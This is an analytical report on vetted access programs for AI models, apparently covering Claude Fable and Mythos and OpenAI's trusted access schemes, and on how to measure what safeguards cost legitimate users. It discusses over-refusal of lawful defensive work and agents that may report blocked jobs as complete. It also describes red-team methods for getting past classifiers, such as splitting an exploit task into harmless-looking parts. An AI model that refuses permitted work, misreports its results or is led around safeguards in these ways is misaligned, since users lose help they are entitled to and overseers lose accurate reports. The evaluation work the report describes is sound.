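# Vetted access programs as natural experiments on what AI safeguards cost legitimate users

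## Safeguards, vetted access and natural experiments

Companies that offer large AI models to the public use safeguards, which are measures that keep the models from helping with certain requests, especially where an answer could assist a cyberattack or the making of a biological or chemical weapon. Safeguards also block people whose work is lawful and useful. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have responded with vetted access programs, in which the company checks who a person or organization is and what they do, then provides a less restricted model than the public gets. People admitted to these programs are called verified users, and those who use the generally available model with all its safeguards are called standard users.

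Penetration testers attack computer systems with the owner's permission to find the weak points before real attackers do. Under the rules of October 2026, two of them at the same bank could ask Claude, Anthropic's model, for code that proves a flaw in the bank's payment server is exploitable, and one could get the code as a verified user while the other sees a notice that a safety check has blocked the request. This is possible because an organization applies once to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and its administrators can decide which employees get a seat. Anthropic opens exploit development to verified penetration testing firms and to in-house teams whose core work is offensive security.

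Suppose that after a month the verified tester has confirmed nine flaws and the colleague six. The safeguard may have kept the colleague from confirming three more. But the administrator may have given the seat to the better tester, or the colleague may have done half of the blocked work with another company's model, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap the safeguard caused.

### Kinds of safeguard

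A trained refusal is built into the model, which the developer trains to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives credential theft as an example of what GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, should refuse. OpenAI also concedes there that intent is hard to judge. A request to find vulnerabilities in some code looks the same whether it comes from an owner who wants to patch them or an intruder.

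*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this ambiguity hurts defenders. It used 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate ranged from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening (closing off insecure settings). These figures are upper bounds, because the software that counted refusals found them in 50% of a validation sample, while human readers found them in 35%. Results from 2024 models are also weak evidence about current ones.

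The finding most relevant to vetted access is that the models refused more often when students wrote that they were on the defending team or had permission, 21.8% against 11.6%. Campbell and colleagues then reworded such prompts to remove the claim while keeping the task, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They describe rewording prompts that the models had refused, and a second try at a refused prompt sometimes succeeds by luck, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, it makes sense that a typed claim should count for little, since an attacker can type it too. In vetted access programs, the company checks the person beforehand and attaches the result to the account, so the evidence doesn't have to come from the conversation.

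A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges risky. Making it stricter usually means that it also blocks more harmless material. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), retraining a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks (prompts built to get around safeguards) cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. False positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks by mistake, rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on a set of graduate-level biology questions.

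False positives account for only part of the help that legitimate users lose. Many requests are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, and companies block a good number of these on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. A classifier that stops a vaccine researcher from getting help with that step is working as designed, but the researcher still loses the help. A company could therefore bring its false positive rate close to zero and still deny legitimate users much of the help they lose now.

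A fallback hands a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how this works on Claude Fable, which is open to the general public. Blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5, and blocked requests about attack techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own apps do this by default, but developers who build on Fable through its API must set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops without being passed to another model.

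Developers can also intervene earlier, by leaving hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, cite Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, whose developers excluded viruses known to infect humans. A company can switch off a classifier for one vetted customer, but if the model never learned the material, someone has to train it further or build another model. Chan and colleagues report that researchers trained Evo 2 further on data from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

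### What vetted access changes

Verification lifts only some blocks. By default, Anthropic blocks both prohibited cyber activities, such as developing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use ones, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Verified defenders can apply to have only the dual-use blocks adjusted. Under OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, admitted institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas of biology, while anything associated with weaponization stays blocked. Practice does not always match the rules. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being able to write ransomware with Claude Opus 4.7 after verification. Anyone comparing verified and standard users therefore has to test what each group's model will do rather than rely on the policy.

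It also matters whether the two groups use the same model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two levels of safeguards, the second available only through trusted access, so comparing their users can in principle isolate the effect of the safeguards. OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind specifically for life sciences research, so its users and standard users have different models as well as different restrictions. Verified users also take on duties, such as the data retention and tighter login security that Anthropic requires, and time spent on compliance reduces whatever they gain.

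The programs go back to May 2025, when an Anthropic report described real-time classifiers aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and exemptions for users with a legitimate business need. Staff vetted these users by hand, checking the organization's legitimacy, its compliance with company policies and its information security. The exemption removed the classifiers but, as far as the report describes, left the model's trained refusals in place. Anthropic recognized that an attacker might get help by abusing an exemption, for instance by stealing a trusted customer's access key, but judged this unlikely, partly because it continued to monitor exempted users.

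OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program was another early scheme, limited to select institutions with service agreements. Most of the others date from 2026:

- OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5.
- Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations a model to secure their software with, in April. The Cyber Verification Program followed in the middle of that month, by the dating of AppSec Santa (2026), a site on application security.
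- OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) came out on April 16. Eligible organizations worldwide could get the model from September 11.
- Rosalind Biodefense, for outside developers of pandemic-preparedness tools, followed on May 29, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*.
- Anthropic reorganized the Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October.

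Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and the program described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also serve biologists. OpenAI's program covers its mainline models.

### The cost of a safeguard

For a given person and a given task, the cost of a safeguard is the value of that person's work with the less restricted model minus its value with the safeguarded one:

cost = V(less restricted) − V(safeguarded)

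V can be in any unit that suits the work, such as confirmed flaws, hours or money. Say the bank's blocked tester would have needed two hours to prove the flaw with the less restricted model. Instead, the tester spends half an hour rewording the request and four hours writing the code by hand. If the code is equally good, the safeguard added two and a half hours of work.

Nobody can observe both values, because the tester does the task once, under one set of safeguards. Statisticians call the two values potential outcomes, and they call the fact that one is always missing the fundamental problem of causal inference. Repeating the task later does not solve this. AppSec Santa includes an account of a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. Comparing the researcher's results before and after approval would not isolate the effect of the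 safeguards, because by the afternoon the researcher had already spent a morning on the task.

This difficulty only partly applies to software. An evaluator can send the same prompt, from the same starting point, to both versions of a model as often as needed, and so measure rates of blocking and scores on standard tests under both conditions. But a person can't repeat a month of work from the same starting point, so the evaluator has to compare averages, using one group of people to estimate what the other would have done. That works only if the two groups would have done equally well with the same model. Self-selection, where people decide for themselves whether to seek verification, is a reason to doubt that they would.

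The cost has four components, and they leave very different traces.

The most obvious harm to legitimate users is unfinished work, when a safeguard blocks a task and the user has no other way to complete it. Automated agents may be the worst affected. Campbell and colleagues argue that a person can reword a refused request, while an agent working alone may fail silently and report the job as complete. They did not test agents, so the size of this effect has not been measured.

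Safeguards can also make legitimate work worse by passing requests to a weaker model. Because the fallback model still produces an answer, a count of completed tasks will show no loss. To measure the loss in quality, someone has to grade both models' answers. This affects more than Fable's users, since Anthropic may also pass flagged cybersecurity requests from Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8.

The time users lose to blocks and appeals includes time spent rewording requests, switching between models and applying for verified status. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. One block can also slow down harmless work later in the conversation. Anthropic explains that after a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches it back, and the original request, still in the conversation, may then trigger another fallback. The classifiers also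 check files and search results, so users may have to look for the cause of a block in text they didn't write.

The company's logs do not record work that users never attempt. People learn what a model will not do and stop asking. Anthropic does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, and a biologist who follows that advice never generates a blocked request. Falling block rates could therefore mean that the classifiers have improved or that more users have stopped asking. Comparing the whole projects of verified and standard users over several months could reveal work that one group took on and the other never considered.

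All four components are losses relative to the user's next best tool. Users who can't get a less restricted model seldom have to work without AI. They may turn to the fallback model, a rival company's product, a model with downloadable weights or an ordinary security scanner, and V(safeguarded) includes whatever they achieve with it. The same block can therefore cause almost no loss for a freelance researcher who may use any model, but a considerable loss for a hospital's security team whose employer has approved a single supplier. Campbell and colleagues see a similar imbalance between attackers, who can pick tools without safeguards, and defenders bound by their organization's rules. The loss also changes over time. In February 2026 OpenAI expected many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, to become broadly available soon. If those models are good enough, users lose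 less each year from an unchanged safeguard.

### What makes a natural experiment credible

Assigning verified status by lottery would be the clean way to estimate what safeguards cost legitimate users on average. Where nobody has done this, researchers may be able to use a natural experiment, in which events or rules, rather than a researcher, determine who gets a treatment in a way that permits a comparison. Bauman and Crane (2026), in *Natural experiments in the built environment*, include new policies among such situations, and a company's decision to open a vetted access program is such a policy. That doesn't guarantee a good comparison, however. Craig, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Experiments*, identify selective exposure as a key challenge, because people who get the treatment differ from those who do not. They ask researchers to start from a clear understanding of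 what determines who gets it.

The classic example of a natural experiment is the London physician John Snow's *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856). Two companies piped river water to south London. Between the cholera epidemics of 1849 and 1853, the Lambeth Company moved its intake upstream, out of reach of the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall Company kept drawing from the Thames at Battersea. The companies had once competed for customers, so in many districts both had pipes in the same streets, and neighboring houses often had different suppliers. When cholera returned in 1854, Snow tried to find out which company supplied each house where someone had died. Over the whole epidemic, the disease killed 160 of every 10,000 people on Southwark and Vauxhall water and 27 of every 10,000 on Lambeth water.

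That gap is large, and the comparison is persuasive because it is hard to think of a confounder, something other than the water that differed between the groups and affected deaths. Owners or occupiers had chosen their supplier years earlier, when neither company's water was clean, and both companies served rich and poor alike. Deaths before the change also support the comparison, because in 1849 the districts that later received some of the improved water had suffered slightly more than the others. Their advantage appeared only after the intake moved.

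Snow also took great care to establish who had received which water. He asked for receipts and tested samples for salt. Southwark and Vauxhall water held nearly 40 grains per gallon, and Lambeth water about one. An official inquiry matched lists of customers to lists of deaths and found a much smaller gap, 125 against 37. Snow blamed wrong house numbers. Since about six times as many deaths had occurred in Southwark and Vauxhall houses, roughly five of every six mistakes would count one of that company's deaths as Lambeth's. Similar errors can affect a study of vetted access. A standard user may borrow a colleague's verified account, and a verified user may still be blocked when a task falls outside the approved tier.

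Vetted access programs assign access far less randomly than water was assigned to households in John Snow's cholera study. Verified users applied for access, mostly because blocks were hurting their work, and the company then chose among them based on the nature of their work and the quality of their security. Both steps favor people who would probably have done well without access or gained a lot from it.

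Some features of these programs resemble the water pipes. Anthropic updated Fable's biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform. The versions hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to get the update later. A laboratory's cloud provider, like a tenant's water company, was often chosen long ago for unrelated reasons. If the delay was long enough, researchers could compare laboratories that had the update with those still waiting for it, and each laboratory with its own earlier record. They would need usage data that the companies hold.

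### Benefits are a separate quantity

Judging whether a safeguard is worthwhile requires an estimate of the harm it prevents as well as the burden it places on legitimate users. The harm prevented is much harder to measure, and it can't be estimated from verified users, because the company admitted them on the ground that they were unlikely to cause harm. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that the risk of AI helping someone build such weapons could not yet be quantified from solid real-world statistics, so it used a largely qualitative standard. By August 2026 it had found in its own assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor in biology significant help that was not available elsewhere. A small chance of a very large catastrophe can outweigh many lost hours, but the size of that chance is still a matter of judgment.

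The cost formula also depends on the less restricted model having been available, and for the general public it may not have been. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the broad classifier gave software engineers the model earlier and took little from biologists, who would otherwise have had no access to Fable in the meantime.

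## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model under two sets of safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that react to requests about security and biology. Claude Mythos 5 went to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing, with the security classifiers lifted. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. The company has since released two more pairs, 5.1 on September 1 and 5.2 on November 9.

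Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that the two models share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirm this for the later pairs. This makes Fable and Mythos the cleanest comparison that any vetted access program offers. When both take the same test under the same conditions, a difference in their scores comes either from the safeguards or from chance. Anthropic also launched the first pair at the same price and with the same 30-day retention of customer data, so neither price nor retention should draw users to one model over the other.

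Mythos comes in more than one configuration, however. At launch, Anthropic lifted the security classifiers for Glasswing partners and planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry classifiers but with the security ones in place. Anthropic ran its capability tests on Mythos with safeguards off. For security work, that setup is close to what a security team gets, but the biology researchers' version would still block the same security requests.

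Some standard users also get part of what Mythos offers. Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, has run on Mythos since version 5.1 and is open to every Claude Enterprise customer. A study that treated those customers as having only Fable would underestimate how much legitimate users lose because of the safeguards.

### What happens when a classifier fires

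Fable's security check has two stages. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

What happens next depends on the product. In the apps, the fallback is automatic, and the user sees a notice naming the Opus model that answered. In the API, the fallback is off by default, and the developer's program receives a refusal with a category. Developers can write code that retries the request elsewhere, or switch on a fallback that runs on Anthropic's servers and marks the response as a fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, with no setting to change this, and log an event each time.

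At launch, every fallback went to Opus 4.8. Fallbacks for biology requests now go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Classifiers can block a task well after it has begun. In one test of exploit writing, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. By then the agent has already done some of the work, and either a weaker model takes over or, in software without a fallback, the task stops.

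This design is useful for research because it records when a safeguard was triggered and by what kind of request. Anthropic and its API customers can see these records, which give more detail than most studies of refusals have had.

### A formula for the loss

On work that triggers no classifier, Fable and Mythos are the same model and should do equally well. On the rest, the user gets the fallback model's answer. The average loss is therefore:

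loss = share of work that triggers the safeguard × (full model's score − fallback model's score)

Suppose 60% of a security team's tasks trigger the classifiers, and on those tasks Mythos would score 80 and the fallback model 50. Averaged over all its tasks, the team loses 0.6 × (80 − 50) = 18 points. If the team works through the API and hasn't switched on the fallback, the blocked tasks score zero and the loss rises to 0.6 × 80 = 48 points.

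The formula covers only the loss from blocked or downgraded answers. It leaves out time spent rewording requests and work people never attempt. Both scores also have to come from tasks that trigger the safeguard, because the gap between a strong model and a weaker one varies greatly across kinds of tasks.

### Scores on general work

On most general benchmarks Anthropic publishes one score for both models. Two benchmarks have separate scores.

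Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that a model carries out at a computer's command line, in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a gap of 5.1 points. Anthropic gives a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in a score) of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. That is about what one gets by treating Fable's 990 runs and Mythos's 660 as independent coin tosses, which gives 1.6 and 1.9. The error of the difference is larger than either:

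√(1.6² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.5 points

The gap is about two standard errors, and a 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 10 points. The safeguards probably lowered Fable's score, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. In the previous pair, Mythos 5 also scored higher than Fable 5, 45% to 42%, which adds a little support. The standard errors also seem to reflect only variation between runs, so a different set of 66 tasks, with more or less biology, could produce a different gap.

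The 5.1-point gap isn't enough to calculate how often the classifiers fired, because very different rates could produce it. If every affected run scored zero, and the affected tasks were otherwise typical, the classifiers would have fired on about 8% of the work, or five or six of the 66 tasks. If Opus 5 instead took over the affected tasks and matched its score on the whole benchmark (52.3%), they would have fired on about 59%.

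The other benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 tasks from scientific research, including the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. But a gap of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from chance. In the 5.1 generation, each model's score on this benchmark had a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Much of that error came from the choice of tasks, and it partly cancels out when both models are tested on the same ones. Even if only the variation between runs remained, the difference could still have a standard error of about 2 points with 700 runs per model, the number used for Fable 5.1. The result is therefore compatible with no loss or with a loss of several points.

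The drop from 5.1 points to 0.7 does not mean that the safeguards now interfere less with legitimate work, since both the benchmark and the model version changed. Both results also come from areas where the classifiers intervene relatively little. For its two security benchmarks and its protein design benchmark, Anthropic published Mythos 5.2 scores but no Fable 5.2 scores.

### Scores on security work

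Anthropic did not report security scores for Fable 5, explaining that the classifiers fired consistently in all of its security tests and Opus 4.8 took over, so Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore an estimate of the capability users lose when requests fall back to Opus. Anthropic also ran security evaluations with Fable 5 in a mode that blocks requests without passing them to another model. Fable made no progress on those tasks, so without a fallback users lose everything Mythos can do on them.

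| Test and measure | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Loss under fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: working exploits | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| ExploitBench: steps completed toward an exploit | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
| OSS-Fuzz: a crash or better | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
| OSS-Fuzz: a write primitive or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

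In the Firefox test, the model gets a set of crashes in an old version of the browser and has to turn one into code that reads and copies a secret. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides the path to a full exploit into 16 steps. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find flaws in open-source software without hints and start exploiting them. In this test, a write primitive is a way to make the program write to memory it shouldn't. In CyberGym, the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a description.

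Chance can't explain these gaps. Even the smallest, on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, is about four times its standard error.

The loss is modest for someone who needs to confirm that a known flaw exists, but close to total for someone who needs a working exploit. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained some control over the program but rarely produced a working exploit. Penetration testers therefore lose far more than people who mainly find and patch flaws.

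Standard users may lose more than the table suggests, because Anthropic ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off, and Opus 4.8 normally has security safeguards of its own. These are looser than Fable's. An automated attacker that kept working around blocks completed 57% of a set of mostly simple offensive tasks on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5. Still, Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 together with the Cyber Verification Program for the dual-use work that Fable blocks, so an unverified tester whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 may be blocked there too.

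Users who keep trying don't seem to recover much of the blocked exploit work. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. It never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but it succeeded in four sessions by splitting the task into parts that looked harmless separately and using a weaker model to help. Few legitimate testers could justify that much effort for code they might write by hand.

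The loss also grows when the top model improves and the fallback model stays the same. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 exploits in 250 attempts (98.0%), but Fable 5.1 still routed security requests to Opus 4.8, which had scored 8.8% in June. The gap had widened to 89 points.

Opus 5 scored 52.4% on the same test. In September the Cyber Verification Program covered Opus 5 but not yet Mythos 5.1, so a verified tester could in principle recover at most about half of the loss. By November, the gap between Mythos and the best Opus model was fairly small on the two security benchmarks that Anthropic published. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% and 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% and 81.3%. A team that already has verified access to Opus 5.5 therefore loses much less by doing without Mythos than the comparison with Fable would suggest.

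### How much security work triggers the classifiers

These scores supply one of the formula's two terms. The other is the share of work that triggers the safeguard, which was 99% in ExploitBench. That share is probably lower for most security professionals, since few of them spend all their time writing browser exploits.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 used tasks closer to ordinary work. Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as patching flaws or responding to an incident. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these tasks than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 is designed to let everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but to block the same search in compiled programs, where the people searching are more often attackers.

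Sampling from other models was sensible because people who have learned to keep security work away from Fable don't appear in Fable's traffic but may well appear in Opus traffic. The sample will still miss anyone who had also given up on the Opus models. A language model classified which sessions were defensive, so its mistakes carry over into the block rates.

Anthropic also ran each complete 5.1 system, including any fallbacks, through about 720 simulated investigations designed to provoke bad behavior. Fable 5.1 ran with all its classifiers and could fall back to Opus models. Mythos 5.1 ran without the security classifiers, and its remaining classifiers could block a conversation but not switch models. Falling back made Fable's behavior slightly worse on several measures because the Opus models were less well aligned. A legitimate user whose request triggers a fallback may therefore get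 an assistant that is a little less trustworthy as well as less capable. The test did not measure how well either system completed useful work, but the same design could be used for that because it compares complete systems as users encounter them.

### Fewer than 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable was effectively as good as Mythos 5 in the rest. The second claim is plausible because the two share the same weights. The average loss across all users is therefore small. For example, if 5% of the work falls back to a model that scores 30 points lower, the average score drops by 1.5 points.

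But a low average can hide a total loss for one profession. Suppose that 3% of sessions are professional security or biology work and that all of them fall back, along with 2% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then:

0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 2% = 4.9%

This fits Anthropic's figure. With the same 30-point gap, the professionals lose 30 points and everyone else loses 0.6.

Anthropic's figure would also fit a milder case, in which the classifiers fire about equally often for everyone. The harsher case is closer to the truth for biologists, at least, because Fable 5 at launch fell back on most biology and chemistry requests. They also lost something of value, since Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models in about 80% of blind comparisons.

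Another problem with counting sessions is that a two-line question and a week of autonomous work both count as one. If each request has a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, a conversation of 10 requests has a 1% chance of at least one fallback, and an agent's run of 500 requests has a 39% chance. Anthropic says Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Fallbacks may therefore be most likely in the sessions where they do the most damage. A rate weighted by working time, or by what customers paid for each session, would be more informative.

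Refusal rates are even less informative about how the safeguards affect legitimate users. In Anthropic's tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01% with its classifiers and model switching active, and Mythos 5 refused 0.03%. Anthropic counted a request as refused only if the model declined to engage with it. An answer from Opus 4.8 after Fable switched models did not count as a refusal, so the rate could stay near zero however often Fable switched.

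### Complaints at launch

Anthropic expected complaints and conceded in the launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, described the limits on Fable's users as unprecedented. ALICE, a firm that tested the safeguards before release, found that they blocked borderline dual-use requests inconsistently. This inconsistency adds to the burden on users, who can't plan around blocks they can't predict.

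According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on requests about AI development, which Anthropic undid within 48 hours. Since then, these requests have triggered a fallback to an Opus model, as other restricted requests do. The change helps researchers as well as users, because when a safeguard acts without notice, users who get a poor answer can't tell whether the cause is a restriction or a limit of the model's ability.

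Anthropic answered the broader complaint by saying it had focused on making the classifiers robust and wide in coverage, and left precision for later, so that it could release sooner. This is a reasonable defense of the launch date, but it gets weaker the longer the broad safeguards stay in place. Anthropic began to narrow them during the summer.

The reply also affects how to read the June results. The launch settings were a deliberately cautious starting point, and Anthropic was not claiming that they struck the right balance. Block rates from June are therefore a poor guide to how much the safeguards hindered legitimate users later in the year.

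### Cost per task and cost per user

Comparing Fable and Mythos scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance on a particular task. To estimate how much they affect a particular person, we also need to know how that person divides their week. Suppose two penetration testers both lose 80 points on exploit writing, roughly the gap in the Firefox test. If one spends 10% of the week on it and the other 60%, and nothing else they do triggers a classifier, they lose 8 and 48 points on average across the week.

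How much the safeguards hurt legitimate users also depends on each person's next best tool. Mowshowitz advised against using Fable for many jobs because it was slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, and people who would have picked Opus anyway lose almost nothing when Fable falls back to it.

To estimate how much the safeguards hinder each user, someone would have to link the fallback records to individual accounts and find out what those people managed to finish. Mythos users doing similar work are the obvious comparison group, but Anthropic selected them from among people who wanted access, so they may differ from Fable users even though both models have the same weights.

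## Changes to Claude Fable's safeguards from June to September 2026

Mythos users differ from Fable users in more than their safeguards. Following the same Fable users as their safeguards change avoids part of this selection problem, because someone who uses Fable in July is usually still doing the same job in August. Four events with known dates changed what Fable users could do between June and September 2026.

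| Date | Change in access or safeguards | Other changes for the same users |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone | None; Opus 4.8 stays available |
| June 26 to July 1 | Mythos 5 returns to some US organizations, then Fable 5 to the public with a stricter cyber classifier | New usage limits for subscribers |
| August 6 | A rewritten biology classifier blocks fewer harmless requests | By now, blocked biology requests go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 |
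| September 1 | Fable 5.1 arrives with fewer cyber interventions (blocks or fallbacks) | A new model, lower bills and a wider range of permitted security work |

### Interrupted time series and difference-in-differences

An interrupted time series needs only one group. Researchers record an outcome at regular intervals, such as tasks completed per week, fit a trend to the weeks before an event and extend it past the event. The gap between the extended trend and what people actually did is the estimated effect. A common version is:

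tasks in week t = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·(t − T)

T is the week of the event, and A is 0 before it and 1 from then on. The trend before the event is a + b·t, c is the sudden jump at the event, and d is any lasting change in weekly growth. With only a few weeks of data before the event, the estimate of b is mostly noise, so extending the trend past the event is unreliable. The estimate of c also includes the effect of anything else that changed in week T.

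Difference-in-differences deals with the second problem by adding a comparison group that the event did not affect. Suppose a new classifier blocks fewer biology requests, and take these invented numbers. Biology users go from 40 completed tasks a week to 52, while coders, whose safeguards stayed the same, go from 50 to 55. The estimate is:

(52 − 40) − (55 − 50) = 12 − 5 = 7 tasks per week

A plain before-and-after comparison would attribute all 12 to the classifier, but the coders' 5 reflects whatever helped everyone, such as a faster service or more practice with the model.

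This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the new classifier, which statisticians call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't check it directly, because they can't see how the biology users would have done under the old classifier. They can check whether the two groups followed the same trend in earlier weeks, much as Snow could look at cholera deaths from before the Lambeth Company moved its intake. The assumption also depends on whether growth is measured in tasks or in percent. If biology users would otherwise have matched the coders' 10% growth, they would have reached 44 tasks, and the estimate would be 8.

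### The June suspension and the staggered return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

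This event is useful as a natural experiment because no customer chose it. A penetration tester who relied on Fable and an accountant who had barely used it lost access on the same day, so the timing was unrelated to how much each customer benefited from Fable.

The suspension removed the whole model, so a fall in people's output would measure how much better Fable 5 was than Opus 4.8 or whatever else they switched to. To measure how much a safeguard hinders legitimate users, researchers would need to see people using the same model with looser safeguards, and nobody got that access in June.

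The suspension could still provide indirect evidence. Fable already passed blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, so a security team that had nearly all its requests blocked should have lost almost nothing on June 12. If such teams worked as before while other software teams slowed down, that would suggest the safeguards had already removed most of Fable's value to the security teams.

Any such study would lack a good baseline, because Fable 5 launched on a Tuesday and was suspended by the weekend. That left less than a full working week of use, when many people were probably still trying the model out. No outside study of what customers lost during the 19 days without Fable appears to have been published.

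Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 in stages, so the organizations still waiting can serve as a comparison group. After a government approval on June 26, a set of US organizations regained access, while foreign partners in Project Glasswing kept waiting. An organization's nationality should have little to do with how much it gains from Mythos. Researchers could therefore compare how the output of US and foreign partners changed after that date, provided the two groups' output had followed similar trends before then.

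However, the approval did not cover all US organizations. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the recipients as select government organizations. If officials chose organizations with the most urgent security work, the comparison would again be skewed toward those with the most to gain. Comparing them with foreign partners would still measure the value of having Mythos at all.

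Fable 5 followed on July 1, first on Anthropic's own platforms and soon afterwards through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers of those three clouds had to wait for reasons unrelated to their work, but they were again waiting for the whole model. Fable 5 also returned with different safeguards.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block the requests it considers risky and, deliberately, some that are probably harmless. It calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. For cybersecurity, Anthropic describes a scale from clearly benign requests, through ambiguous ones such as finding vulnerabilities, to clearly harmful ones such as building a chain of exploits. The classifiers are meant to catch all ambiguous and harmful requests, and the safety margin also covers the benign requests closest to the ambiguous ones.

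The margin makes up for the classifiers' mistakes. If a classifier judges a harmful request to be somewhat safer than it is, the request may still be blocked. Someone who gets a request past the block will often reach only the harmless material in the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch and expected users to find it frustrating.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 biology requests, 15 are dual-use or harmful and another 85 fall within the safety margin. The classifier blocks all 100, though the 85 in the margin are probably harmless. Removing the margin would cut blocks by 85% and still block the 15 dual-use or harmful requests.

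Anthropic has also used "false positive" in two senses. In its June and August posts, the term includes deliberate blocks in the safety margin. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts only blocks that the classifier is not intended to make. In this second sense, a model can have both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives, which is how the card describes Fable 5.1. Researchers who track false positives over these months therefore need to know which sense applies to each figure.

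### The stricter cyber classifier of July

The export order followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the exposed behavior was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it still trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

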